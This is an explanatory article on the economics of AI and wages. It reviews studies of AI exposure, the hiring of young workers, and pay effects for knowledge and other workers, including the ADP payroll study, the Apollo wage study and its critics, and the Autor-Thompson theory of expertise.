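# How AI affects the pay of knowledge workers and other workers, and how the gains from rapid growth could be shared

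## How does a new technology change what people are paid?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks which used to need human thought, such as writing, translating, programming and answering questions. Labour economists study its effect on pay with much the same methods they have used for earlier machines, from power looms to industrial robots. AI differs from most of those machines in two ways. Current systems are far better at desk work than at physical work, so office workers and professionals are likely to feel the effects before builders or cleaners do. AI also runs on costly chips and data centres, known collectively as compute, which a fairly small number of firms own, so some of the income that now goes to workers may go to those firms instead.

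Three groups matter here: knowledge workers, other workers, and owners of capital, meaning people who own companies, machines, buildings or compute. The groups overlap, since a nurse with a pension fund, for example, is a worker who also owns a little capital.

### Who counts as a knowledge worker

A knowledge worker is someone who mostly handles information and could do most of their work at a computer, such as an accountant, a programmer or a claims handler. There is no official count of knowledge workers, so researchers use stand-ins. The best known is the share of jobs that people could do entirely from home. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, estimated this share from surveys of working conditions, which covered things like how often people use email and whether they work outdoors every day. They found that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home,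 and that these jobs accounted for about 46% of US wages. Average pay in these jobs was therefore about 45% higher than in the rest.

A stricter test counts fewer jobs as remote. The research organisation Epoch AI had a language model label every task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, as remote or not. The model labelled about 34% of tasks as remote, but only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled that way. Part of the gap with the broader estimate probably arose because people accepted remote versions of services during the pandemic, such as a doctor's appointment by video, that they would normally want in person. The estimate of over a third of jobs and nearly half of pay is therefore generous, and many of the jobs it counts include some work that can't be done remotely.

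### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Machines rarely take over a whole job at once, so economists break jobs into tasks. An electrician, for example, plans a cable route, strips and installs the cable, tests the circuit and writes the invoice. A new tool may change only one of these tasks.

Automation means that a machine does a task in place of a person, while augmentation means that it makes a person more productive at a task they still do. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, illustrate both with the electrician. A robot that installs cabling by itself automates the task. Even if cheaper cabling leads builders to order far more of it, the robots do the extra work, and the electrician's training in installation loses its market value. An electric cable stripper augments the electrician, who still does the job but finishes it sooner.

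Augmentation does not reliably raise pay. If electricians with better tools install twice as much cable but customers do not want twice as much, the price of installation drops, possibly by enough that electricians earn less than before. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore class the effect of augmentation on pay as ambiguous. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that when a machine takes over a task, the value of the remaining work depends on whether the job then requires more expertise or less.

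AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, or that researchers observe it doing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has compared the two measures. Its theoretical measure counts a task fully if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, half if the model would need extra software built around it, and not at all otherwise. Its observed measure counts tasks that appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude, with full weight for uses that automate the task and half weight for uses that help a person do it. In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure was 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics and bartenders, had no observed exposure. The most exposed quarter of workers earned 47%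 more on average than this group.

The observed figures probably understate how far AI has spread because they cover only one company's products. The theoretical ratings are based on the language models of early 2023. A high score doesn't mean that pay will fall. The theoretical ratings measure how much AI could speed up work, and a worker whom AI makes twice as fast may earn more or less.

### What sets the price of work

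The standard account of pay starts from the marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of an input. Suppose a bakery with three bakers takes in $900 a day after paying for ingredients, and a fourth baker would raise that to $1,100, so the fourth baker's marginal product is $200 a day. The bakery would lose money by paying more than $200, and if it offered much less, a rival could hire the baker away and still profit. If all four are equally skilled, any of them could be the one who leaves, so all four earn about $200. Real labour markets only approximate this, because minimum wages, union bargaining and custom also affect pay, and an employer with few rivals can pay less than the marginal product.

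Pay depends on the value of one more worker, which can be low even when the work as a whole is essential. Acemoglu and colleagues compare school crossing guards, who earn around $40,000 a year in the United States, with air traffic controllers, who earn about $145,000. Both jobs prevent collisions, but almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, while a controller needs years of classes and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship. A technology can therefore cut pay by making a skill abundant, even if the skill remains just as useful. Machine translation threatens the pay of professional translators in this way, no matter how much translation the world still needs.

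A technology can lower or raise a worker's marginal product, depending on whether the two are substitutes or complements. A dishwashing machine and a person who washes dishes are substitutes, because more of one makes the other less needed. A stethoscope and a doctor are complements, because the instrument makes the doctor's judgement worth more.

The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which firms shift the mix of two inputs when the relative price of the inputs changes by 1%. Suppose robots become 10% cheaper relative to workers. With an elasticity of 2, firms use about 20% more robots per worker, so spending on robots rises relative to spending on wages (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). With an elasticity of 0.5, they use only about 5% more, so relative spending on robots falls (0.9 × 1.05 ≈ 0.95). An input that becomes cheap and plentiful takes a smaller share of income if the elasticity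 is below 1 (the inputs are complements) and a larger share if it is above 1 (they are substitutes).

Epoch AI illustrates the two cases with farming and textiles. Machines made food cheap, but people wanted only so much of it, and agriculture shrank from most of the economy in many pre-industrial societies to 1–2% of US output today. Powered looms made cloth cheap too, yet the British textile industry's share of the economy grew during the Industrial Revolution. If AI made desk work plentiful, its share of the economy could shrink or grow, depending on the elasticity of substitution between desk work and other work. Epoch AI tries values from 0.5 to 10, a range wide enough to allow either outcome.

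An elasticity of substitution applies to a particular pair of inputs. The elasticity between desk work and physical work is a different quantity from the elasticity between workers and machines, so a published estimate of one is weak evidence about the other.

### The labour share and average pay

The labour share is the fraction of total income that workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits; the rest goes to owners of capital. Multiply it by total output and the result is the total pay of all workers. Divide that by the number of workers, and average pay comes out as

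average pay = labour share × output per worker.

Average pay equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share, the fraction of output paid to workers. This is true under any theory of wages, so a falling labour share does not by itself show that pay is falling. In a hypothetical economy where each worker produces $150,000 a year and the labour share is 60%, average pay is $90,000. With the share cut to 50% by automation, average pay would still rise if output per worker grew to more than $180,000.

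| | Before | Output per worker up 10% | Up 20% | Up 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | $150,000 | $165,000 | $180,000 | $195,000 |
| Labour share | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average pay | $90,000 | $82,500 | $90,000 | $97,500 |
| Change in pay | – | −8% | 0 | +8% |
| Owners' income per worker | $60,000 | $82,500 | $90,000 | $97,500 |

If workers' share of output falls from 60% to 50%, their pay rises only if output per worker grows by more than 20%, because 60 divided by 50 is 1.2. If the share fell from 60% to 30%, output per worker would have to double to keep pay the same. Owners do better than workers in every column.

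Something like the last column may have happened in the United States. The US labour share has declined over recent decades while real wages have grown, and *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that the decline itself accounted for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. The paper argues that automation reduces workers' share of output but also raises output by letting the economy make better use of its machines. Where capital per worker is high, the second effect can be larger. For the United States, the paper calculates that a 1% fall in the labour share raises average wages by about 2.4%, because a 3.4% gain from higher output outweighs the direct 1% loss.

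The direction of that result is more credible than its size. Autor and Kausik's formula includes the logarithm of capital per hour of work, so the answer depends on the unit used to measure capital. Their approach also assumes competitive markets. They acknowledge that if the labour share falls because firms gain market power and raise their prices, wages drop with no offsetting gain.

The identity gives only the average pay of people who have work. That average could stay the same while programmers' pay fell and electricians' pay rose. If AI pushed the lowest-paid people out of work, the average would rise because it would no longer include them.

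### Displacement and productivity effects

The identity does not explain why a technology changes the labour share and output by the amounts it does. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) follows a widely used framework by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In its model, each task goes to people or machines, whichever is more efficient, and wages equal the marginal product of labour in the tasks people still do. Moving another task to machines pushes pay down by crowding the displaced workers into the remaining tasks (the displacement effect). It also pushes pay up by increasing total output, and with it demand for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). The labour share falls whichever effect is larger.

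Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, derives a compact version in which workers, ordinary capital and AI capital together produce output. When AI capital grows by 1%, the percentage change in the wage is

(1 − α)s − ρs.

The first term is the productivity effect and the second is the displacement effect. α is the weight of ordinary capital in production (0.33), s is AI's share of the combined contribution of labour and AI (0.206), and ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI. Yango sets σ at 2, so ρ is 0.5. With 10% more AI capital, output per worker rises by 1.38% and the labour share falls by 1.03%. The wage rises by the difference, 0.35%, as the pay identity implies when written in percentage changes.

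In this formula, the labour share falls whenever σ is above 1, but the wage falls only when σ is above 1/α, which is about 3 here. When σ is between 1 and 3, AI both raises pay and shrinks the labour share, so AI and labour can be "substitutes" without wages falling. If σ is 5 and the other numbers stay the same, the same 10% expansion cuts the wage by about 0.27%.

Yango considers a σ above 3 implausible because published estimates run from about 0.4 to 1.3. But those estimates are for labour and capital in general, and the capital was mostly machines that could do a narrow set of things. An AI system that can do most of an analyst's work is a much closer substitute for the analyst, and nobody has yet measured σ for that case. The model also has only one kind of worker, so it cannot show knowledge workers' pay falling while other workers' pay rises.

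It also leaves out new tasks, which raise both output and labour's share of income. Computer networks and fibre-optic cabling, for example, gave electricians new work that required new expertise. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten US workers in 2018 were in specialties that did not exist in 1940. Over the long run, such tasks have replaced much of the expert work that machines took over. No one knows how fast AI will create new tasks.

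### Relative pay, real pay and total income

Claims that AI is good or bad for workers often conflict because they refer to different measures of pay or income. Relative pay is what one group earns compared with another. Real pay is what a wage can buy. Total income is pay plus everything else a person receives, such as dividends, interest, pensions and government payments.

Relative and real pay can move in opposite directions. Suppose a software tester's salary falls from $100,000 to $95,000, an electrician's rises from $60,000 to $66,000, and AI lowers prices by 10%. The tester's lead over the electrician shrinks from 67% to 44%, but the tester can buy nearly 6% more than before. Cheaper goods do not always make up for a lower wage. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI complements gain throughout, while the wages of workers it substitutes for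 can fall outright as firms adopt it. The effect on real pay also depends on what people buy, since AI may make software and legal advice cheap long before it affects rents.

A worker's total income also depends on how much capital they own. In the table above, when output per worker rises by 10%, average pay falls by $7,500 a year and owners' income rises by $22,500 per worker. A worker on average pay who owned an equal share of the country's capital would gain $15,000 a year, while one who owned none would lose $7,500.

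## Has AI lowered pay or hiring among knowledge workers so far?

AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people into office jobs exposed to AI in the United States, though economists disagree about how much. The evidence on pay is weaker. Some studies find that pay in exposed occupations has fallen behind, others find no effect, and one finds that it has grown faster than elsewhere. None of the main studies has found large job losses across the economy.

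### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records for a fixed set of firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by theoretical exposure to AI, divided them into fifths, and tracked employment by age in each fifth from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

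Jobs exposed to AI overlap with knowledge work enough for these figures to be the best available guide to knowledge workers, but the match is imperfect. Bank tellers, receptionists and filing clerks have fairly high exposure, although they mostly work on site. Lawyers and family therapists could work from home but have fairly low exposure.

By June 2026, total employment at the firms had risen by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

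The 19% is a gap between two groups of young workers, so it overstates how many jobs the young have lost in total. If a graduate who would have become a junior programmer takes a warehouse job instead, exposed jobs lose one young worker and less exposed jobs gain one, which widens the gap without changing total employment. Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2%, though that is still poor given that the firms' overall workforce grew by 6%.

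The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose a job after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. A New York Fed survey from August 2026 also found few layoffs. Among service firms using AI, 34% were retraining staff and only 4% reported layoffs, according to Apollo's *AI Is Retraining Workers, Not Replacing Them* (2026). In California, however, Hyman and colleagues found signs of higher layoff rates among exposed workers with degrees.

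Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by whether people use AI to automate tasks or to help with them, based on Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude. Where use of AI to automate tasks was one standard deviation higher (roughly the difference between a typical occupation and a fairly high-use one), employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% more. The effect shrank steadily with age. Using AI for help had no clear effect on employment among young workers, and went with about 2% more employment among workers aged 41 to 49. Later usage data gave similar results. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is part of the cause, because there is no obvious reason a general slump in office hiring would be worse in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks.

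The proposed explanation is that language models have absorbed much of the codified knowledge, found in textbooks and written procedures, that makes up most of what recent graduates know. Experienced staff also have tacit knowledge learned through practice, such as how to calm an angry client. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored occupations on both kinds of knowledge. Entry-level employment grew more slowly where codified knowledge mattered most, but this result is no longer statistically significant after they adjust for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. The link between tacit knowledge and faster employment growth for experienced workers remains significant after the same adjustment.

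### How much of the gap is due to AI

In the summary of their results in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI caused the gap, and they name several reasons for caution.

Jobs more and less exposed to AI had already diverged before ChatGPT. Office work held up well in the pandemic while many other jobs disappeared. By mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs, relative to the least exposed fifth, was about 13 percentage points above its level in 2018 and 2019. It has since fallen by about 30 points, to about 17 points below that level. Relative employment had returned to its old level in late 2022 but kept falling for more than three years, which suggests that the end of the pandemic boom isn't the full explanation. This doesn't show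 that AI caused the rest of the fall.

Higher interest rates could also explain the decline among young workers, because they make firms slower to hire. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this sensitivity, the relative decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations stayed at about 18 points. Their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and works best for industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect of the 2022 increases on software and finance.

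Remote work might also discourage firms from hiring beginners, who learn a lot by sitting near colleagues. Adjusting for remote work reduces the decline only from 18 points to 15. But Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link with AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. The two teams therefore seem to disagree because they used different data or defined junior workers differently.

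Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees changes the estimate most, cutting it from 18 points to 9. In a larger set of firms, which the researchers could follow only from 2021, the same adjustment cuts it from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The unadjusted estimate is closer to the truth if AI is good at what people learn at university, because the adjustment then removes part of AI's effect. If the market for graduates weakened for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the adjusted estimate is closer.

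Comparing occupations with similar levels of education doesn't settle this. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and rose in the least exposed, as expected if AI were the cause. In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, young people's employment generally fell, with little difference by exposure. This weakens the case that AI caused the troubles of graduates in particular. But the test is weak because no graduate occupation is in the least exposed fifth, so there is no truly unexposed group to compare with.

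The payroll figures also show a larger gap between the most and least exposed young workers than the national data do. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP sample and 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, where the margin of error includes zero. The two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young workers in exposed jobs doing better than their peers. Part of the difference comes from changes the Census Bureau made to the survey's population weights in 2024. The agreement in professional services is reassuring for a study of knowledge workers, but it would be a mistake to apply the 19% to the whole US economy. ADP's sample also leans towards large firms, so it could miss young people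 who moved to small ones. ADP helps fund the Stanford lab that produced the study, although it can review the paper only for confidential information.

Other US data are mixed. A Census Bureau paper by L. C. Tucker found a similar pattern by age and industry in government employment records. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that the rates at which highly exposed workers find and switch jobs have fallen more than those of other workers since language models arrived. One would expect fewer moves between jobs if firms were hiring less and laying off few people.

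Studies of unemployment find much smaller effects. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, they found that unemployment had risen less for workers in occupations more exposed to AI. Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* adds that the difference was too small to detect for three of their five exposure measures. The survey is far smaller than ADP's records, so it provides little information about 22-year-olds in particular occupations. It also classes unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who never found a first job in programming does not count as an unemployed programmer, so a fall in entry-level hiring hardly affects an occupation's unemployment rate.

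Young people are clearly having trouble finding work. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026 and suggests that AI may be part of the reason. But that rate covers graduates in every field, and hiring has fallen generally, so it doesn't isolate AI's effect. Firms have been hiring and firing less since 2022, which hurts people who don't already have a job.

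### What has happened to pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found very little sign that AI has lowered pay. Base salaries, adjusted for inflation, followed much the same path in occupations more and less exposed to AI, for both young and older workers. Economic theory predicts that if firms want fewer junior analysts, for example, their pay will fall along with the number of jobs.

Average salary can change just because the mix of workers changes. Suppose a firm has 80 senior programmers on $140,000 and 20 juniors on $80,000, for an average of $128,000. If ten juniors leave and are not replaced, the average rises to about $133,000, although nobody got a raise. The researchers therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Starting pay had no obvious link with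 exposure for young hires, and rose slightly faster in exposed jobs for older hires. These differences were small compared with the gap in employment.

Employers rarely cut salaries, even when they want fewer workers, so hiring may respond sooner than pay. Another possible explanation, based on Autor and Thompson's argument about expertise, is that AI raises pay in jobs where it takes over simple tasks and lowers it in jobs where it takes over expert tasks. The ADP figures also leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up a large part of income in well-paid exposed jobs, so they would miss cuts to that income.

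By contrast, *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) links exposure to AI with lower wages. It compares pay across combinations of occupation and industry, so accountants in hospitals and accountants in banks count separately. High exposure (the 90th percentile), compared with low exposure (the 10th), was associated with a 4.9% fall in wages and no detectable change in employment. In data from Revelio, a company that collects job postings and employment histories, the fall was 8.7% for advertised wages and 10.8% for starting wages.

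The finding on starting wages conflicts most sharply with the ADP study. If new hires in exposed jobs earn about a tenth less, payroll records covering millions of workers should show some sign of it. Those records are the better source on this point because they show what employers actually paid, but they come mainly from large firms, and smaller employers may have cut their offers more.

### The Apollo study and its critics

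The pay study that drew the most press coverage in 2026 was *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo Global Management. Edlich and Slok matched official wage data for 2015 to 2025 with Anthropic's data on Claude use, which left 321 of about 800 occupations. They defined an occupation as highly exposed if AI use covered at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance. They compared pay in these occupations with pay in the others, before and after the start of 2023.

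They report that real wage growth in the exposed occupations was 6.7% lower and that employment did not detectably change. They conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages instead of cutting staff. Their data cover wages and headcounts but not profits, so the data cannot show where any gains went. The employment estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a tenth.

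Eleven occupations count as highly exposed, and they employ 5.8 million people, or 3.7% of the workforce. Edlich and Slok give the change in real pay between 2022 and 2024 for each occupation, and IT之家's *新研究：AI对就业市场的真正威胁不是失业，而是让加薪更困难* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, lists those with falling pay. The table below covers all of the highly exposed occupations except financial and investment analysts.

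| Occupation | Share of US workers | Change in real pay, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 1.73% | +2.6% |
| Wholesale and manufacturing sales representatives (non-technical) | 0.70% | −1.3% |
| Market research analysts | 0.33% | +2.1% |
| Computer programmers | 0.24% | −6.1% |
| Data entry keyers | 0.14% | +3.2% |
| Medical records specialists | 0.12% | +2.1% |
| Database architects | 0.08% | −2.7% |
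| Software testers | 0.05% | −2.9% |
| Medical transcriptionists | 0.03% | −1.5% |
| Statistical assistants | 0.02% | −5.4% |

Pay fell in six of these occupations, but most of the six are small. Customer service representatives make up nearly half of the highly exposed workers, and their real pay rose. Weighted by number of workers, real pay in the ten occupations rose by about 0.9% over the two years. Weighted equally, it fell by about 1%, compared with an average gain of 0.4% across all 321 occupations. Neither figure is close to a 6.7% loss. Part of the difference may be due to 2025, which the table leaves out, or to slower growth in these occupations before 2022.

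The 6.7% estimate also depends heavily on the cutoff for high exposure. Lowering the cutoff from half of tasks to 40% shrinks the effect to 1.9%, and raising it to 60% shrinks the effect to 1.7%, which is not statistically significant. The main estimate is more than three times as large as either of these, although Edlich and Slok describe it as lying between them.

The paper's estimate for blue-collar workers may explain why. None of the eleven exposed occupations is a blue-collar job, so the calculation would work only if it used each occupation's exposure score instead of dividing occupations into exposed and unexposed. If the headline estimate did the same, then 6.7% would be the predicted gap between an occupation with no AI use and one where AI use covers every task. The gap between the eleven occupations and the rest would then be about 3%. The same doubt applies to the paper's most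 striking claims, a 24.3% drop for service workers and a 10.7% drop for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations. The service figure also comes from only about 20 occupations, and Edlich and Slok advise caution about it.

Economists quoted by CNBC in September 2026 were sceptical of the study for other reasons, which 凤凰网科技's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026) retells in Chinese. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, accepts that AI could reduce demand and pay for some jobs, but considers the sample too small for a convincing conclusion. He also said that cheaper software leaves firms with money to spend on other things, which raises demand for other workers. Part of the gap would then reflect gains for those workers. He added that technology firms hired too many people after the pandemic, and that the effect of correcting this is hard to separate from the effect of AI.

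Daron Acemoglu sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly changed pay in any industry or for any group of workers, partly because many occupations still make little use of specialised AI tools. He does think evidence of an effect on entry-level jobs is growing. He also expects that AI may eventually reduce wages more than employment in the United States, where workers move between jobs easily and the safety net is thin.

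### Why studies of pay disagree

Vanguard, another investment firm, published nearly the opposite result seven months before Apollo. Axios' *AI is creating more work, countering the doomers for now* (2025) reports that Vanguard found faster job and wage growth in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the rest. According to KEYT, a local television station, real wage growth rose from 0.1% before the pandemic to 3.8% after it in exposed occupations, and from 0.5% to 0.7% in other occupations.

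Vanguard left out 2020 to 2022 because the labour market was so unusual then, while Apollo included those years in its "before" period. Firms were competing hard for programmers and analysts at the time, so treating 2021 and 2022 as normal will make later pay in those jobs look poor, even if AI has no effect. But leaving the boom out makes any growth in exposed jobs during those years look like growth that came afterwards. A careful study would show each year separately and check whether exposed and unexposed occupations were moving together beforehand.

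The studies also differ in which jobs they classify as exposed. The exposed group in the ADP study is two-fifths of occupations, which employed 57% of the young workers in the sample in November 2022. Apollo's exposed group contains 3.7% of the whole workforce. Theoretical ratings of exposure tend to agree with each other fairly well, but their correlations with Anthropic's usage data are only about 0.55 to 0.65. Usage data record real behaviour, but they change over time, so sorting occupations by their 2026 usage may pick out the ones that had already changed most. Edlich and Slok cite a survey by Bick and colleagues in which existing exposure measures explained only about half of the differences in AI use between workers.

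Better-paid workers are also more exposed to AI, depending on how they use it, according to Monroe (2025) in *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers*, for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. Anything else that affects high and low earners differently can therefore look like an effect of AI. For instance, pay for low-paid workers rose unusually fast in the tight job market after the pandemic, which would have narrowed the gap with office workers even without language models. Automating and helping uses can also push employment in opposite directions, as they did in the ADP study, so a single exposure score that mixes them may show no overall effect. The Dallas Fed, for example, found no link between exposure and wage growth across 205 occupations.

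Comparisons between occupations have a more basic limitation, which Zipperer's point about software illustrates. They measure the difference between two groups, which can change because of either group. Suppose programmers' real pay stays flat while electricians' pay rises by 7%. The comparison would show an effect of minus 7% on programmers, though no programmer earns less than before. This case is realistic because electricians and construction workers are in high demand to build data centres, as Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) notes in its report on the Apollo study. AI would then have caused the gap by raising electricians' pay. Comparisons can also miss a real loss. If AI lowered pay by 3% for exposed and unexposed workers alike, the comparison would show no effect.

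Axios suggests that executives' constant talk about replacing staff may frighten workers out of asking for raises or changing jobs. Pay could then fall in occupations exposed to AI before AI does much of the work. A study comparing these occupations with others would count this as a wage effect of AI. That would be correct in a sense, but the result would be weak evidence of how well AI can substitute for people.

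The official wage data also pose a problem for both Apollo and Azar and colleagues, because they blur sudden changes and make it hard to tell in which year pay shifted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases each year's occupational figures on three years of surveys and adjusts the older answers for general wage growth. The 2023 figures therefore consist mostly of answers that employers gave before ChatGPT existed.

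### Evidence from firms and workers that use AI

Some researchers look at who uses AI instead of relying on exposure scores. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers at 7,000 firms that took up AI tools in 2023 and 2024. Digital Applied (2026), a business blog, reports that the study found no significant effect on wages or hours. The paper is now called *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*; an earlier version was called *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

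This is good evidence that early chatbots had little effect on the pay of people already in work, because it follows people who actually had the tools. But it covers the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which could draft an email or a piece of code, so it is weak evidence about anything since, including the agents of 2026, which can complete a day's programming on their own. Danish wages may also respond slowly because they depend heavily on collective agreements.

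In the United States, the payments company Ramp linked 21,559 firms' spending on AI to their workforce records. Firms that adopted AI increased their headcount by 10% over the following two years, according to Apollo's *Jevons Paradox* (2026). AI may not have caused this growth, since growing firms have more money to spend on new software and more reason to buy it. The firms that adopted AI may also be winning business from competitors that then shrink.

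Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not tell which ADP firms used AI, because the records are anonymous, so they compared states. In the states with the highest use of Claude, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19%, and the fall was smallest in the states with the lowest use. The cause is again uncertain, because the states that use AI most may also have had the largest hiring booms in 2021 and 2022.

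### Pay since the summer of 2026

Bernstein (2026), in *August Jobs*, reports that US private-sector hourly wages rose by 3.1% in the year to August, probably less than prices for a fifth month in a row. Wages for middle- and lower-paid workers rose by 3.3%, so better-paid workers must have gained less than the average. This is what we would expect if AI were holding down knowledge workers' pay, but the difference is small.

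There are several ordinary explanations for the slowdown. Wages rose unusually fast after the pandemic, and their growth has since returned to roughly its earlier rate. High-paying industries such as technology have been cutting staff while restaurants, hotels and health care add jobs, which lowers average pay even if no individual's wage changes. Workers' share of national income has also reached a record low, but Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports an economist's view that the productivity gains so far predate AI.

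Berger (2026) reports in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* that job postings on Indeed rose above their year-earlier level in late September, after almost four years of declines. The declines began at about the time ChatGPT appeared and interest rates rose, so the recovery could help separate the two effects. If hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI picks up along with other hiring, the general slump was probably the main reason they had trouble finding work. If they keep falling further behind as other hiring recovers, the evidence that AI is responsible will be much stronger.

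## Why does AI raise pay in some knowledge jobs and lower it in others?

Average pay in occupations exposed to AI may have changed little because it has risen in some and fallen in others. Economists point to four things that affect whether pay rises or falls: which of a job's tasks AI takes over, whether the worker's knowledge comes from study or practice, whether AI works alone or only assists, and how much more of the work customers buy once it is cheaper.

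### Which tasks AI takes over

Autor and Thompson assume that workers can do any task up to their own level of expertise but none above it, and that everyone in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. If machines take over a job's easy tasks, the people who stay spend more time on the hard ones, and those who were only good at the easy part no longer qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. If machines take over the hard tasks instead, many more people can do what is left, so employment grows and pay falls.

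Computers changed the work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks after 1980. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving accounting clerks to reconcile accounts and solve problems. Stock-control systems and handheld scanners took over inventory clerks' tracking and pricing calculations, leaving them mainly to count and stock goods.

| | US jobs, 1980 | US jobs, 2018 | Change | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 | Change |
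|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Average real pay in the United States rose by about a quarter over the same period. Relative to that average, accounting clerks' pay rose roughly 10% and inventory clerks' pay fell roughly 30%. Inventory clerks had been the better paid of the two in 1980. Easier entry is probably not the only reason there are so many more inventory clerks, since online shopping also created a lot of warehouse work.

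Autor and Thompson also tested the idea on 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They scored the expertise of each task by how rare and specialised the words in its official description were, and compared the task lists of 1977 with those of 2018. When an occupation's score rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, pay rose by about 1.8% and employment fell by about 5%. The people who kept their jobs gained, but the occupation's total pay fell by about 3%.

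These effects are modest, and changes in expertise alone explain only about 4% of the differences in pay growth between occupations. The scoring method also works badly for managers, an important group of knowledge workers, because their job descriptions use vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". Autor and Thompson could not tell how much of the change in pay came from existing workers earning more or less, and how much from different people doing the job.

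The same task can be the easy part of one job and the hard part of another. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, point out that writing routine code is a chore for a senior software engineer but most of what a junior one has to offer. They expect AI to raise the pay of seniors and lower the pay of entrants, while perhaps opening the field to people who know what they want to build but can't program well. AI that diagnoses illness could lower doctors' pay by taking over one of their expert tasks. Nurse practitioners could earn more if licensing rules let them take on diagnosis.

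Firms have so far hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, and starting pay has barely changed in the ADP payroll records, whereas Autor and Thompson expected lower pay and possibly more jobs for junior programmers. They also found that occupations that lose tasks tend to lose jobs, whether the expertise they require rises or falls. AI may have taken over so many of juniors' tasks that the resulting job losses outweigh the jobs added by easier entry.

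Job adverts provide a more direct test. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey compared hundreds of millions of adverts in 39 countries before and after the release of ChatGPT, as summarised in King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). The number of adverts fell by 6.1% on average in occupations where AI could do many of the tasks. Pay rose where AI could do the less skilled tasks and fell where it could do the expert ones, as Autor and Thompson would predict. The rise was slight, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026).

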